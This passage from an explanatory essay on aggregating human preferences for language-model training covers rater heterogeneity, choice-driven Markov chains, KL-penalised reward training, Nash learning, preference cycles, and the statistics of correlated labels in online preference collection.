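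Asking the same rater the same question twice would distinguish the two populations. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that lasting division can be measured as the gap between how often two raters disagree and how often one rater disagrees with themselves. When A is one of the options, two random raters disagree 37.5% of the time in both populations. In the mild population, raters also contradict themselves 37.5% of the time. In the divided population, committed raters almost never contradict themselves and indifferent raters do so half the time, for an average of 25%. The test works only if raters judge afresh the second time, because raters who remember and repeat their first answer would make even the mild population look divided.

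Saravanan and colleagues also consider letting raters decline to choose, which measures how many have no preference, a number that forced choices hide. In the 101-answer case, this would show directly that half the raters didn't care, if those raters used the option honestly.

Raters could also pick the best of three answers. If A is one of the three, it wins 67% of the time in the divided population and 60% in the mild one, so even one choice per rater gives some evidence of division. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) argues that such three-way preferences are necessary when raters differ in ways the developer cannot observe.

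If each person chose once from a list of all 101 answers, their choice would be a draw from their own distribution, and A would get 49.5% of the votes. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) starts from this kind of voting because the vote totals directly estimate total utility when people vote in proportion to their utilities. However, nobody can list every possible paragraph.

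A statistical model that allows for several kinds of rater can sometimes find them in pooled data. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, fitted such a model to human choices from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should sacrifice. The fitted mix of orderings was as varied as about 2.6 equally common ones. But this approach relies on patterns that a single ordering cannot explain. The 101-answer data contain none, so a method that favours the simplest adequate explanation would find only one group of raters.

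Developers therefore need to know which choices came from the same person, and few public datasets record this. *Whose Gold?* (2026) used one that does, MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons. The two pools made opposite choices on 29.8% of items, yet ranked the six language models in the same order. With only two labels per pool, chance must account for some of these reversals. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a stable leaderboard as evidence that raters agree. Two other well-known datasets were unsuitable for the comparison because PRISM has only one participant per conversation and HelpSteer2 provides combined scores without rater identities.

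### One chain per rater

Within-rater chains avoid pooling, and the researcher can average the finished distributions with equal weight. Committed raters' chains spend 98% of their time at A and indifferent raters' chains spend 1%, so the average is 49.5%. The method needs no statistical model of how raters differ, and it would give the correct 2.9% for the mild population.

It needs many choices from each person. A committed rater whose chain starts elsewhere first sees A after about 100 proposals on average. After 100 proposals, 37% of these raters still haven't seen it, and after 300, 5% haven't. If every chain starts at an answer other than A and the researcher keeps all the states, A's average share is 19% after 100 choices per rater and 40% after 500. Discarding early states helps only for raters who have seen A by then.

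Until that happens, a committed rater looks the same as an indifferent one, because both choose evenly among the other 100 answers. Comparing several chains from the same person may not reveal the problem either, because if none has reached A, they will all seem to have settled on an even spread.

The starting point can make a large difference. If every chain began at A, the average would be nearly right within a few choices, because committed raters would stay there and indifferent ones would leave after about two steps. But the researcher would have to know A was worth trying, and real raters may each have a different favourite. For text, it might work to ask each rater to write an answer they like and start their chain there, although they may not think of the answer they would like best.

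One could also fit a separate reward model to each rater. As Gölz and colleagues note, enough comparisons from one rater would recover their utilities, up to a constant. Only about one random pair in 50 includes A, so this would also be slow if every answer needed its own score. Real reward models generalise between similar answers, so they need fewer comparisons, but they can generalise wrongly.

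### Is the average the right target?

The 49.5% figure is the chance of getting A if someone picks a rater at random and then draws an answer from that rater's distribution, so it reasonably describes what a divided group wants or expects.

The average is a poor rule for choosing what to show people. Half the raters want A and the other half don't mind, so always giving A would please the first group without making the second worse off. A system that followed the average would give something else half the time, which would benefit nobody. Pooling does no harm here if a developer needs only one good answer, because it ranks A first, and training with a weak penalty would make the model produce A nearly always.

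There are also several ways to average, and Shirali and colleagues favour averaging the raters' rewards. They show that, under mild conditions, only a weighted average of rewards ranks answers the same way for every set of rewards consistent with the choices. Committed raters have a reward gap of ln 4,900 between A and each other answer, and indifferent raters have a gap of zero. The average gap is ln 70, which gives A a share of 70/170, or 41%.

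Shirali and colleagues also give a way to learn this average without separate reward models. One rater of each type judges every pair, and the developer keeps only the unanimous verdicts. In the 101-answer case, the unanimous verdicts favour A by 4,900 to 1, and dividing the log of those odds by the number of types gives ln 70. They tested the method on chatbot conversations with three simulated types of rater, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. The resulting reward model agreed with the true average on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for ordinary pooling. They also prove that with more than three types, any method of this kind that reliably finds the right answer has to discard every disagreement.

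Averaging rewards gives more weight to people with extreme preferences. If the committed raters put 99.98% on A instead of 98%, averaging the rewards would raise A's share from 41% to 88%, while averaging the distributions would raise it only from 49.5% to 50.5%. That sensitivity is useful when strong preferences reflect real need. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly well-off users would prefer not to read about grants for low-income students. Pooling teaches the chatbot to leave the grants out, although a minority of users depend on them. But Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A rater who chooses very consistently can also be mistaken for one with strong preferences.

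There is also a case for Borda count, which Halpern and colleagues describe as favouring compromises over answers that divide people. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which one third of users strongly want long summaries, one third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer a medium length. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, against 1 for medium ones, but medium summaries win 50.3% of their comparisons with either. Shirali and colleagues regard this as promoting mediocrity, but someone who has to send everybody the same summary might reasonably consider a medium one a safe choice.

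Another approach is to give each answer a share equal to the proportion of raters who like it best. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that pooled comparisons limit these proportions but cannot determine them. Raters who like an answer best prefer it to every other answer, so if raters choose consistently, the proportion cannot exceed the answer's lowest win rate. A's proportion could therefore be anything up to 75%. Kim and colleagues use such limits to build a policy that gives every group some representation without knowing which raters belong to which group.

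Gölz and colleagues ask how much average utility pooling can lose in the worst case. With one comparison per rater, no method can guarantee more than a certain fraction of the best achievable average, and that fraction shrinks as raters become more consistent. If a rater's reward gap between a worthless answer and a perfect one is 8.5 points, roughly the committed raters' gap, the best possible guarantee is less than a quarter. In their worst case, a small minority love one answer and the majority slightly prefer all the others. These preferences cancel out when pooled, so each answer in any pair is chosen half the time and the data don't show which answer is best.

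## Markov Chain from Human Feedback: when a model supplies the candidates

In the 101-answer case, the computer could propose every answer equally often because it had a complete list. A real prompt has no such list, so a language model has to write the candidates, and it will write some answers far more often than others. The chain then reflects the model's tendencies as well as the raters' preferences.

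### How the model's tendencies enter the result

Suppose the reference model writes each new candidate from the prompt alone, without seeing the current one, and let q(y) be the probability that it writes y. The raters follow the Barker rule with sharpness γ. If the chains are distributed in proportion to q · f^γ, the flow from x to y is proportional to

q(x) · f(x)^γ · q(y) · f(y)^γ / (f(x)^γ + f(y)^γ)

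Swapping x and y changes nothing, so detailed balance holds and the chain samples from q · f^γ.

For example, suppose the model writes answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time, and raters with a sharpness of 1 favour B by four to one. If 500 chains start at A and 500 at B, the model proposes B to 100 of the chains at A, and raters accept 80 of those proposals. It proposes A to 400 of the chains at B, and raters again accept 80, so the split stays even. Someone who took the chain as a record of the raters' preferences would conclude that they had no preference between the two answers, much as the face generator could make raters appear to hold a stereotype.

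The formula also gives little indication of how long the chain takes to settle into its long-run proportions. If the model writes B once in 1,000 drafts and raters favour it by 999 to 1, the chain again divides its time equally in the long run. But each visit to either answer lasts about 1,000 steps, so a chain of a few hundred choices that starts at A will probably never reach B.

A researcher might instead ask the model to rewrite the current answer. If repeated rewriting without raters would converge to a distribution m and satisfy detailed balance with respect to it, then the chain with raters samples from m · f^γ, by the same proof. Symmetric proposals are the case in which m is uniform. But a language model's rewrites need not satisfy detailed balance with respect to any distribution, and without it there is no such simple formula. Independent drafts are easier to analyse, even if raters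 reject more of them.

### The same distribution as preference training

In preference training, the penalty for differing from the reference model is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average of ln(π(x)/q(x)) over the trained model's outputs, where π(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the trained and reference models produce output x. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities.

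Let ℓ = ln f be the raters' valuation and β the weight of the penalty. Training looks for the π that maximises the average, over outputs from π, of

ℓ(x) − β · ln(π(x)/q(x))

To find it, define π*(x) = q(x) · e^(ℓ(x)/β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for ℓ and substituting turns the quantity to maximise into

β · ln Z − β · (KL divergence of π from π*)

The first term is a constant and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice is π = π*. Since e^ℓ = f, π* is proportional to q · f^(1/β). Setting the penalty weight β to 1/γ gives q · f^γ, the distribution the chain samples from.

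So, in theory, raters choosing between drafts from a fixed model would produce samples from the target distribution of preference training without any further training. But every prompt needs its own long run of human choices, whereas a trained model can answer new prompts.

The weight of 1/γ applies when rewards are in units of ℓ. A reward model fitted to the raters' choices learns γ · ℓ, so in its units the matching weight is 1. If a developer sets the weight at 0.1 instead, the target distribution uses f raised to the power 10γ. In the A and B example, that changes the even split to odds of 262,144 to 1 for B. A weak penalty therefore concentrates the distribution far more than the raters' own choices would.

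In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) regard the factor q as a bias because even a perfect reward model does not remove it. When they drew random pairs of responses from two language models, the reference model often gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more moderate. They suspect length is the cause, since each extra word makes a text less probable. Comparing individual texts therefore exaggerates the problem. A model may be far more likely to write a particular short answer than a particular long one, but still give long answers most of the time because there are so many of them.

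### Dividing by q

In principle, the correction is simply to count each visit to x as 1/q(x) visits. In the example, the 500 chains at A count as 625 and the 500 at B as 2,500, which restores the raters' 80% preference for B.

With long texts, a few samples dominate the total. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word), and the text's probability is the product of these. If a typical token has a probability of 0.5, an answer of 120 tokens counts about a million times as much as one of 100 tokens. Even if the logs of the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of only 3, about the effect of four such tokens, it takes roughly 8,000 weighted samples to carry as much information as one unweighted sample.

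Even a perfect correction for q would leave a target distribution made up mostly of gibberish, because q also keeps the text readable. OPT-1.3B, one of the models Xiao and colleagues used, has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, which allows about 10^470 strings of 100 tokens, nearly all of them meaningless. If raters scored every sensible answer a billion times higher than every meaningless string, the meaningless strings would still have almost all the probability.

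Xiao and colleagues ran into this problem when they replaced the usual penalty with one whose target is e^R alone, where R is the fitted reward. OPT-1.3B stopped producing human-like text. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts each next token, was 2,343.56, compared with 7.24 after ordinary preference training. The effect was much smaller for the larger Llama-2-7B, which had a perplexity of 7.15, compared with 5.48. The researchers suggest that the reward model gives unreliable scores to meaningless text.

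Their remedy is to match the reward model only among responses to which the reference model assigns a reasonably high probability. This reduced the divergence between the trained model's distribution and the reward model's by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. Those figures measure agreement with a reward model, not with people. Which responses qualify still depends on the reference model, and a minimum probability for a whole response tends to exclude long ones.

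Another option is to divide by how often the model produces each kind of answer. Suppose some answers to a question about mortgages recommend a fixed rate and the rest a variable one. A researcher can generate a few hundred drafts, count each kind, and divide the chain's visits to each kind by its share of the drafts. If the shares are 80% and 20%, the divisors differ only by a factor of four. This corrects the balance between recommendations but not the model's influence on the wording.

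### A chain with a fitted model of choice

Koriyama and Liang call their algorithm Markov Chain from Human Feedback. It uses human comparisons to fit a function U(x, y), which is large when people tend to prefer y to x, and a computer then runs the chain. One natural choice for U is the log-odds of the preference, so U(x, y) = ln 2 if two thirds of people prefer y. From the current answer x, the next answer is y with probability

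q(y) · e^U(x, y) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over every possible next answer, including x itself.

In the A and B example, U is ln 4 from A to B and −ln 4 from B to A. A chain at A gives A a weight of 0.8 and B a weight of 0.2 × 4, or 0.8. A chain at B gives A a weight of 0.8 × ¼, or 0.2, and B a weight of 0.2. The two weights are equal in both cases, so the chain has a 50% chance of being at A after one round, wherever it starts. The rater-driven Barker chain has the same stationary distribution but closes only 32% of the gap to that distribution with each choice.

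The same thing happens whenever the Bradley–Terry model holds, because U(x, y) is then R(y) − R(x), and the part that depends on x cancels between the numerator and Z(x). So every round draws from q · e^R, the same distribution that reward-based training aims for.

A Barker step needs one draft and one human choice, whereas a round of this faster algorithm has to consider every possible next answer. One way to do so is rejection sampling, in which the model keeps writing drafts until the computer accepts one, with the probability of accepting each draft proportional to e^U(x, y). From A, the computer would always accept a draft of B and accept a draft of A one time in four, so a round would take 2.5 drafts on average. If the best answers are rare and people strongly prefer them, a round could take thousands of drafts. Koriyama and Liang mention this approach among others but leave a practical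 implementation to future work.

Another advantage of the Barker chain is that a person judges every candidate, including the strange ones for which a fitted U is least reliable. Koriyama and Liang prove that errors in U change the stationary distribution by at most a constant times the largest error. This bound is useful if U is accurate everywhere, but if U is far too high for even one type of answer, the bound becomes too loose to be useful.

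### Measuring what a reward cannot express

When no reward fits the choices exactly, the next answer depends on the current one. Koriyama and Liang measure this dependence by finding functions a(x) and b(y) whose sum is as close as possible to U(x, y), then taking the largest remaining error over all pairs. This error, the additive defect D, is zero if U comes from a Bradley–Terry model.

The defect determines how quickly the starting answer stops influencing the chain. In each round, whatever the current answer, the chain has a probability of at least e^(−2D) of drawing from one fixed distribution, proportional to q · e^b. Such a draw doesn't depend on the starting answer, so each round multiplies the distance between the chain's distribution and the stationary one by at most 1 − e^(−2D). A second argument shows that this factor is also at most D, so the smaller bound applies.

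In the cycle from the opening section, two thirds of raters prefer B to A, two thirds prefer C to B and two thirds prefer A to C. Each preference has log-odds of ln 2, or 0.69. By symmetry no reward can help, so D is also 0.69. The two limits are 0.75 and 0.69, so at most 2.6% of the initial distance remains after ten rounds. The guarantee is much weaker for D = 2, where the distance could shrink by as little as 1.8% per round and take 38 rounds to halve.

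Strong preferences do not slow the chain down if a reward can express them. Raters might prefer sensible answers to nonsense by 1,000 to 1, and D could still be zero. But D is a maximum over all pairs, so three unusual answers in a strong cycle can make the guarantee useless even if the model almost never writes them.

Researchers can estimate D from comparisons of three answers at a time. The log-odds of B over A, C over B and A over C sum to zero under a Bradley–Terry model, and to 3 · ln 2 in this cycle. Koriyama and Liang prove that D lies between a third of the largest such sum and the sum itself. They do not report an estimate from human comparisons.

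D can be small even when raters disagree. The raters were divided over the 101 answers, but their pooled choices fitted a Bradley–Terry model perfectly, so the additive defect is zero. If the reference model generated all the answers equally often, the algorithm would give A the same 2.9% as the pooled reward model.

### Two rounds on a cycle

Suppose the reference model writes A half the time, and B and C a quarter of the time each. The algorithm starts from this distribution and changes it as follows.

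| Rounds | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 46.7% | 30.7% | 22.6% |
| 2 | 44.9% | 30.5% | 24.7% |
| Many | 45.5% | 30.0% | 24.5% |

In the first round, every candidate competes against the reference model's drafts. Half of those drafts are A, which tends to lose to B and beat C, so B's share grows and C's shrinks. B is more common by the second round, and C does well against B, so C recovers most of its share.

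Koriyama and Liang prove a general version of this for small D. The first round matches reward-based training in which each answer's reward is its average log-odds against the reference model's drafts. The second round adds a correction for what that reward leaves out, and all later rounds together change the result by an amount that is small compared with D. If rounds are expensive, a developer could therefore stop after two.

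In this example, D is too large for the theorem to be accurate. Reward-based training with those average log-odds gives A 49.6%, three points more than the first round. If the majorities were 52% instead of two thirds, the two percentages would agree to within a tenth of a point, but there would be almost no cycle to correct for. So the theorem is most useful when a reward model is already nearly right.

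Apart from the proofs, the paper's evidence consists of small simulations without human raters or a language model. In one, 20 outputs have equal reference probabilities, each output has a random quality, and each pair has a random interaction. The simulated distribution differs from that of reward-based training almost exactly as the first-order formula predicts.

### Nash learning

Koriyama and Liang compare their algorithm with Nash learning from human feedback, which also avoids scoring answers one at a time. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) train a model to predict which of two responses a random person would prefer. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, which here is a policy (a distribution over responses) that wins at least half its comparisons against every other policy. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each move a third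 of the time.

With a penalty for moving away from the reference model, there is exactly one such policy. Without the penalty, the result depends on whether there is a Condorcet winner, an answer that beats every other answer by a majority. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that if there is a Condorcet winner, the policy produces only that answer. If there isn't one and no pair is tied, the policy mixes at least three answers. Among the 101 answers, A wins 75% of its comparisons, so unpenalised Nash learning would always produce A. Like pooling, it would give the same result if every rater mildly preferred A.

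Munos and colleagues argue that Nash learning respects the diversity of preferences better than reward-based training. In their example there are three types of people and three answers. Each type firmly prefers one answer to another and is otherwise indifferent, and the three preferences form a cycle. If the types make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, the Nash policy gives the three answers 34%, 34% and 32% of the time. A policy that maximises a fitted reward always gives the same answer, and a slight change in the population proportions switches it to a different one.

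That contrast holds only without the penalty, because reward-based training with a penalty also keeps a mixture. The next table applies several methods to the cycle from the previous example, with the same reference model. The three computed methods use log-odds and, where applicable, a penalty weight of 1.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model fitted to pairs of drafts | 49.6% | 29.4% | 21.0% |
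| Rater-driven Barker chain | 48.6% | 29.7% | 21.6% |
| Nash learning | 47.7% | 30.0% | 22.3% |
| Markov Chain from Human Feedback | 45.5% | 30.0% | 24.5% |

The methods differ by at most about four percentage points. The reference model has a larger effect, because if it wrote all three answers equally often, every method would give each answer a third. No row is the correct one, because a cycle has no underlying f to recover.

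The methods give different results as the penalty weakens. Reward-based training moves towards producing only B, which has the highest reward only because it beats A, the most common draft. Nash learning and Markov Chain from Human Feedback both move towards producing each draft a third of the time. If a large panel votes at each step, the Barker chain's choices become sharper, and the split becomes 40% A, 40% B and 20% C. The chain leaves C quickly because the model often proposes A, which beats C. It stays longer at A and B because the model proposes the drafts that beat them less often.

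In practice, Nash learning has to solve a new optimisation problem at each iteration, and reliable convergence usually requires sampling from a blend of the current model and an earlier one, which is hard to do exactly. Koriyama and Liang's method reuses a single sampler, but nobody has yet shown that it works at scale. Koriyama and Liang also consider Nash learning too pessimistic, because it optimises against the worst possible opponent, whereas someone revising a draft only needs to improve on that draft.

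Munos and colleagues tested Nash learning by training language models to summarise text and having another AI model, PaLM 2 Large, rather than people, compare the summaries. PaLM 2 Large chose the best version of Nash learning over a reward-trained model 59.8% of the time. They caution that this doesn't prove Nash learning is superior, because the two methods relied on different trained judges, whose quality may have differed.

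### How common are cycles?

The case for both methods is strongest if human preferences contain large cycles. Pooling judgements from different raters can create such cycles even when each rater is consistent. Chawla and colleagues make the same argument about language models, because a model's repeated choices can mix several consistent orderings.

Liu and colleagues prove that, with three or more raters, at least one cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. With three raters, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of answers, so it is about ten times lower with a hundred times as many answers.

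These results assume that raters draw their complete rankings at random and that every ranking is possible. Real raters agree that a correct answer beats gibberish, which rules out most rankings. A single cycle among thousands of poor answers would also satisfy the theorem, but it would hardly matter to a developer.

Experiments so far show that models can learn cycles, but provide less evidence of how often people produce them. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) represent each response by a list of numbers instead of a single score. On a dataset of cyclic preferences they assembled, their model was almost perfect, while a Bradley–Terry model did no better than guessing. This is expected in theory, because the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores in a balanced cycle are equal. Three of the six possible rankings of three answers would still get two of the three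 comparisons right.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, giving each response an ordinary reward plus a separate cyclic part. They point out that a purely cyclic model can struggle to represent an answer that beats everything else. On RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, the combination improved one small model's score by 1.23%, with particularly good results on questions with several equally good answers. This modest gain may come as much from handling ties better as from capturing real cycles. The clearest improvements were on synthetic data with cycles built in.

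### Revising until the user is satisfied

A chain can also be useful before it reaches its stationary distribution. Koriyama and Liang imagine a user who keeps asking for another answer until the right one appears. In their example, majority preferences among three answers form a cycle, and the user wants one of the three. If the computer drafts each answer independently, the user needs three attempts on average. If it always moves to the answer that most people prefer to the current one, the user needs two on average, because the chain goes round the cycle and reaches the right answer on the first, second or third attempt with equal probability.

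But a computer that avoided repeating itself would also need two attempts on average, so this example, with only three answers, doesn't show that preferences speed up the search. Koriyama and Liang have a more general result for preferences that balance out, so that no answer is better than average. Giving the current answer at least a little weight shortens the wait for answers involved in unusually strong preferences, in either direction. It lengthens the wait for answers that people don't feel strongly about, so a user with an unusual request might be better off with independent drafts.

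### Human choices over free text

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have had human raters run a choice chain over free-text answers from a language model, though a search could easily have missed one. Each existing study lacks one of these elements.

People have written, labelled and edited sentences for one another in chains, as in the study of conversational tones, but those chains record what people produce. Hsu and colleagues designed a version of the choice chain for fixed collections of items, including words and short texts. A researcher could apply it to a few hundred answers written in advance. If the computer proposes them symmetrically, the chain samples from f^γ over that collection, without any need to divide by q. The model's tendencies would still influence which answers were in the collection, and near-duplicates would count separately.

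In other studies, a computer makes the choices. *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026) describes a chain of written hypotheses in which a language model revises the current hypothesis and a computer accepts or rejects the revision based on how well it predicts data. The acceptance formula does not correct for the model being more likely to propose some revisions than others, so the chain may not converge to the distribution that the data alone would justify. In *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (2022), the language model BERT ran the chains of sentences by itself. The researchers recruited 1,016 people to rate how natural 4,040 sentences sounded, but the ratings came after the chains had run and did not affect them.

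A first experiment with human raters could be quite small. It could use a prompt with two recognisable kinds of answer, where the model writes the first kind 80% of the time and raters, in separate comparisons, favour the second by four to one. If answers of the same kind are about equally good, the formula predicts an even split between the two kinds. Successive choices would be correlated, so 1,000 of them would carry about as much information as 190 independent draws and would measure the split to within about seven percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish the predicted 50% from the 80% that the second kind would get from the raters' preferences alone.

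## Online preference collection: raters who are neither independent nor unchanging

Developers already collect human choices between free-text answers on a far larger scale than that. In online preference collection, raters compare outputs of the current model, the developer trains a new model on their choices, and raters then compare outputs of the new one. Earlier judgements therefore affect which candidates raters see later, as in a choice chain. But the proof that a chain samples from raters' preferences also requires that no choice depends on earlier trials and that raters keep the same standards. Both are hard to ensure over months of paid work.

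### Rounds of comparison

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained an early assistant this way. Raters recruited on crowdwork sites asked a model for help with any text-based task. At each turn they saw two responses and picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from that response. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

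The first 44,000 comparisons of helpfulness used a model with no preference training. For the next 52,000, a system typically wrote 16 responses and an early reward model selected the best. The last 22,000 came mainly from models that Anthropic had already trained on preference data and replaced roughly every week for about five weeks. After each round, the researchers mixed the new comparisons with the old ones and trained new reward models and assistants.

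The researchers wanted more data on very good responses, for which the reward models were least reliable. To test the approach, they trained two assistants on about 44,000 comparisons each, one using only the first source and the other using all three sources equally. Raters preferred the assistant trained on all three. Because the datasets were the same size, its advantage did not come from having more data, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the weekly updates from that of selecting the best of 16 responses.

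Meta worked on a larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023), its report on an openly released family of language models, describes over a million comparisons collected in 14 weekly batches. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta collected new comparisons in each of six rounds for the next generation.

Current practice is harder to describe because companies publish few details. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what AI developers disclose, found no figures for the volume of preference data behind Anthropic's later models. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the fuller recent accounts, describing work on Meta's AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team began in January 2024, built 15 versions, and released the last eight between August 2024 and April 2025. After each version, they sampled conversations from users and internal testers,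 had raters compare how engaging alternative responses were, fitted Bradley–Terry reward models and trained the next version. Since the aim was to keep people chatting, the process may differ from how companies train general assistants.

### How one round affects the next

In a choice chain, the next pair depends only on the current winner, whereas in online collection earlier judgements affect later pairs in several ways, one of which occurs within a single conversation. In one part of Anthropic's project, raters tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful of two responses, so conversations tended to become more harmful, and the data contained little about how to respond well once that had happened. Bai and colleagues think this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. Nie and colleagues avoided such effects in their pre-launch evaluations by continuing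 each conversation from a randomly chosen response, regardless of which one the rater preferred.

Judgements also carry over from round to round. For Llama 3, Meta trained each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, so a choice made in the first round could still influence the reward model in the sixth. A further stage, which trained the language model directly on comparisons, used only the latest batches.

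Earlier results can even determine which comparisons people make. When deciding which prompts to include, Nie and colleagues used reward scores to judge each prompt's difficulty. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a website where users vote on answers from two models. The site collects more votes on pairs of models that have performed similarly, because those are the hardest to rank.

Online preference collection is a Markov chain only if its state includes every comparison so far and the models trained on them. Because the dataset keeps growing, the process never returns to an earlier state and has no stationary distribution. Each choice also matters much less than in a chain of human judgements, where it decides the next state, because a reward model has to fit it along with thousands of others. The pooled choices still give an estimate, and its quality depends on how independent and stable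 the raters are.

### Ten thousand labels from fifty raters

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives the standard formula for fitting a reward model. The formula adds up one term for each comparison and does not identify the rater, so it treats 10,000 labels from 50 raters the same as 10,000 labels from 10,000 people.

Labels from the same person are usually correlated, because that person has particular tastes. Suppose each rater gives m labels, each label has variance v, and any two labels from the same rater have a correlation of ρ. The variance of a rater's total is then m · v for the labels themselves plus ρ · v for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of labels. This equals m · v · (1 + (m − 1)ρ), whereas independent labels would give m · v. Correlation therefore inflates the variance by the factor in brackets, and

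equivalent number of independent labels = total labels / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 200 labels per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the divisor is 10.95, so the 10,000 labels carry about as much information as 913 independent ones.

Even a correlation of 0.05 implies sizeable differences between raters. Suppose raters prefer the longer of two answers about 50% of the time on average. Their personal rates then have a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, so some favour the longer answer 40% of the time and others 60%. The margin of error for the average is about 3.2 points, compared with 1 point if the labels were independent.

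The table shows how the number of raters matters when the correlation is 0.05.

| Total labels | Raters | Labels per rater | Equivalent independent labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | 200 | 913 |
| 20,000 | 50 | 400 | 955 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 1,681 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 6,897 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |

Doubling the number of labels from the same 50 people adds almost nothing, and however many labels they give, the information can't exceed that of 50/0.05, or 1,000, independent labels. Doubling the number of people helps much more, even if the total number of labels stays the same.

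Unequal workloads further reduce the effective number of independent labels. Bai and colleagues found that roughly 20 of their raters had produced about 80% of the data. If 20 people each gave 400 of the 10,000 labels and 2,000 others gave one each, a correlation of 0.05 between labels from the same person would make a simple average only as precise as one from about 590 independent labels. By contrast, *Chatbot Arena* had collected about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users by January 2024, or fewer than three each. If everyone had voted equally often, the same correlation would leave the equivalent of about 220,000 independent votes. That makes the average precise, but people who visit such a website may not be typical.

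The loss also depends on what the developer wants to know. For example, if the computer randomly chooses which answer goes on the left, a rater's preference for long answers creates no correlation among that rater's left-or-right choices.

Developers can check whether labels are independent by estimating the margin of error twice, first by resampling individual comparisons and then by resampling whole raters with all their labels. If the second margin is much larger, the labels are not independent. Developers can also test a reward model on people whose labels were not in its training data, because a model that has learned a few people's habits will do worse on others. In a sample of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's reward model matched the raters' choices, which it was trained to predict, more often than those of the company's own researchers. The researchers agreed with the raters only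 about 63% of the time.

### When everyone has the same reason to agree

Raters' judgements can also be correlated, and recruiting more raters does not remove the error they share. Shared instructions are the most obvious cause. Anthropic mostly let raters decide what "helpful" meant, but told them that "lying isn't helpful". Instructions are supposed to make raters judge more alike, so this correlation is a problem only if the developer treats the results as what people prefer in general.

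Suppose that different reasonable wordings would typically move the share of raters who prefer the longer answer by five percentage points in either direction. The variance between wordings is then 0.0025, compared with 0.25 for a single independent label near an even split. Labels collected under one wording, however many there are, therefore provide at most as much evidence about preferences in general as 100 independent labels. A developer can measure the effect by randomly assigning each rater one of two wordings and comparing the two groups' choices.

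Shared biases can also defeat quality control. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, consider a case in which a rater prefers the longer of two answers and reviewers then check the label. If the reviewers like long answers too, their approval may reflect the same bias. Yang and colleagues prove that treating such reviews as independent can produce arbitrarily high confidence in a wrong label.

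For example, suppose a label is equally likely to be right or wrong. Unbiased reviewers approve a right label 80% of the time and a wrong one 40% of the time, so each approval doubles the odds that the label is right. After ten approvals, the odds are more than 1,000 to 1. But suppose that in half of all cases, whether the label is right or wrong, a shared bias makes every reviewer approve. Without that bias, ten reviewers would all approve a right label only 11% of the time, so ten approvals mostly indicate bias. The correct odds after ten approvals are then only 1.1 to 1, lower than the 1.4 to 1 after three.

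Yang and colleagues identify conditions under which collecting a new label can resolve doubt that reviewing the old one again cannot. In simulations, tracking correctness and bias together reduced the expected loss from errors and checking by only 4.65% on average, compared with tracking them separately. A simpler check is to give raters pairs matched on the suspected cause, such as length, and see whether they agree less. Nie and colleagues filter out pairs that differ too much in length or number of emojis, partly to stop the reward model from relying on such features.

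### Suggestions and earlier scores

People become even less independent if they see an answer before giving their own. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this in a preregistered experiment with 410 people. In the main part, five people read each of 200 excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 and marked which of 20 themes were present. A theme counted if at least three of the five chose it.

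When people chose themes without help, 40% of GPT-4's themes matched the majority's choice. When other people saw GPT-4's themes as suggestions, 81% to 87% matched, depending on how the suggestions appeared on the screen. The figure was in this range even when the interface disclosed that the suggestions came from an AI. GPT-4's score, on a 0-to-1 scale that penalises both missed and wrongly added themes, rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its answers had not changed. The number of excerpts with a theme about basing vaccine decisions on data rose from 4 to 19.

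The suggestions may have helped people notice themes they would otherwise have missed. There was no independent right answer, so the experiment cannot show which set of labels was better. But anyone who used the second set to evaluate GPT-4 would partly be measuring GPT-4's influence on the raters.

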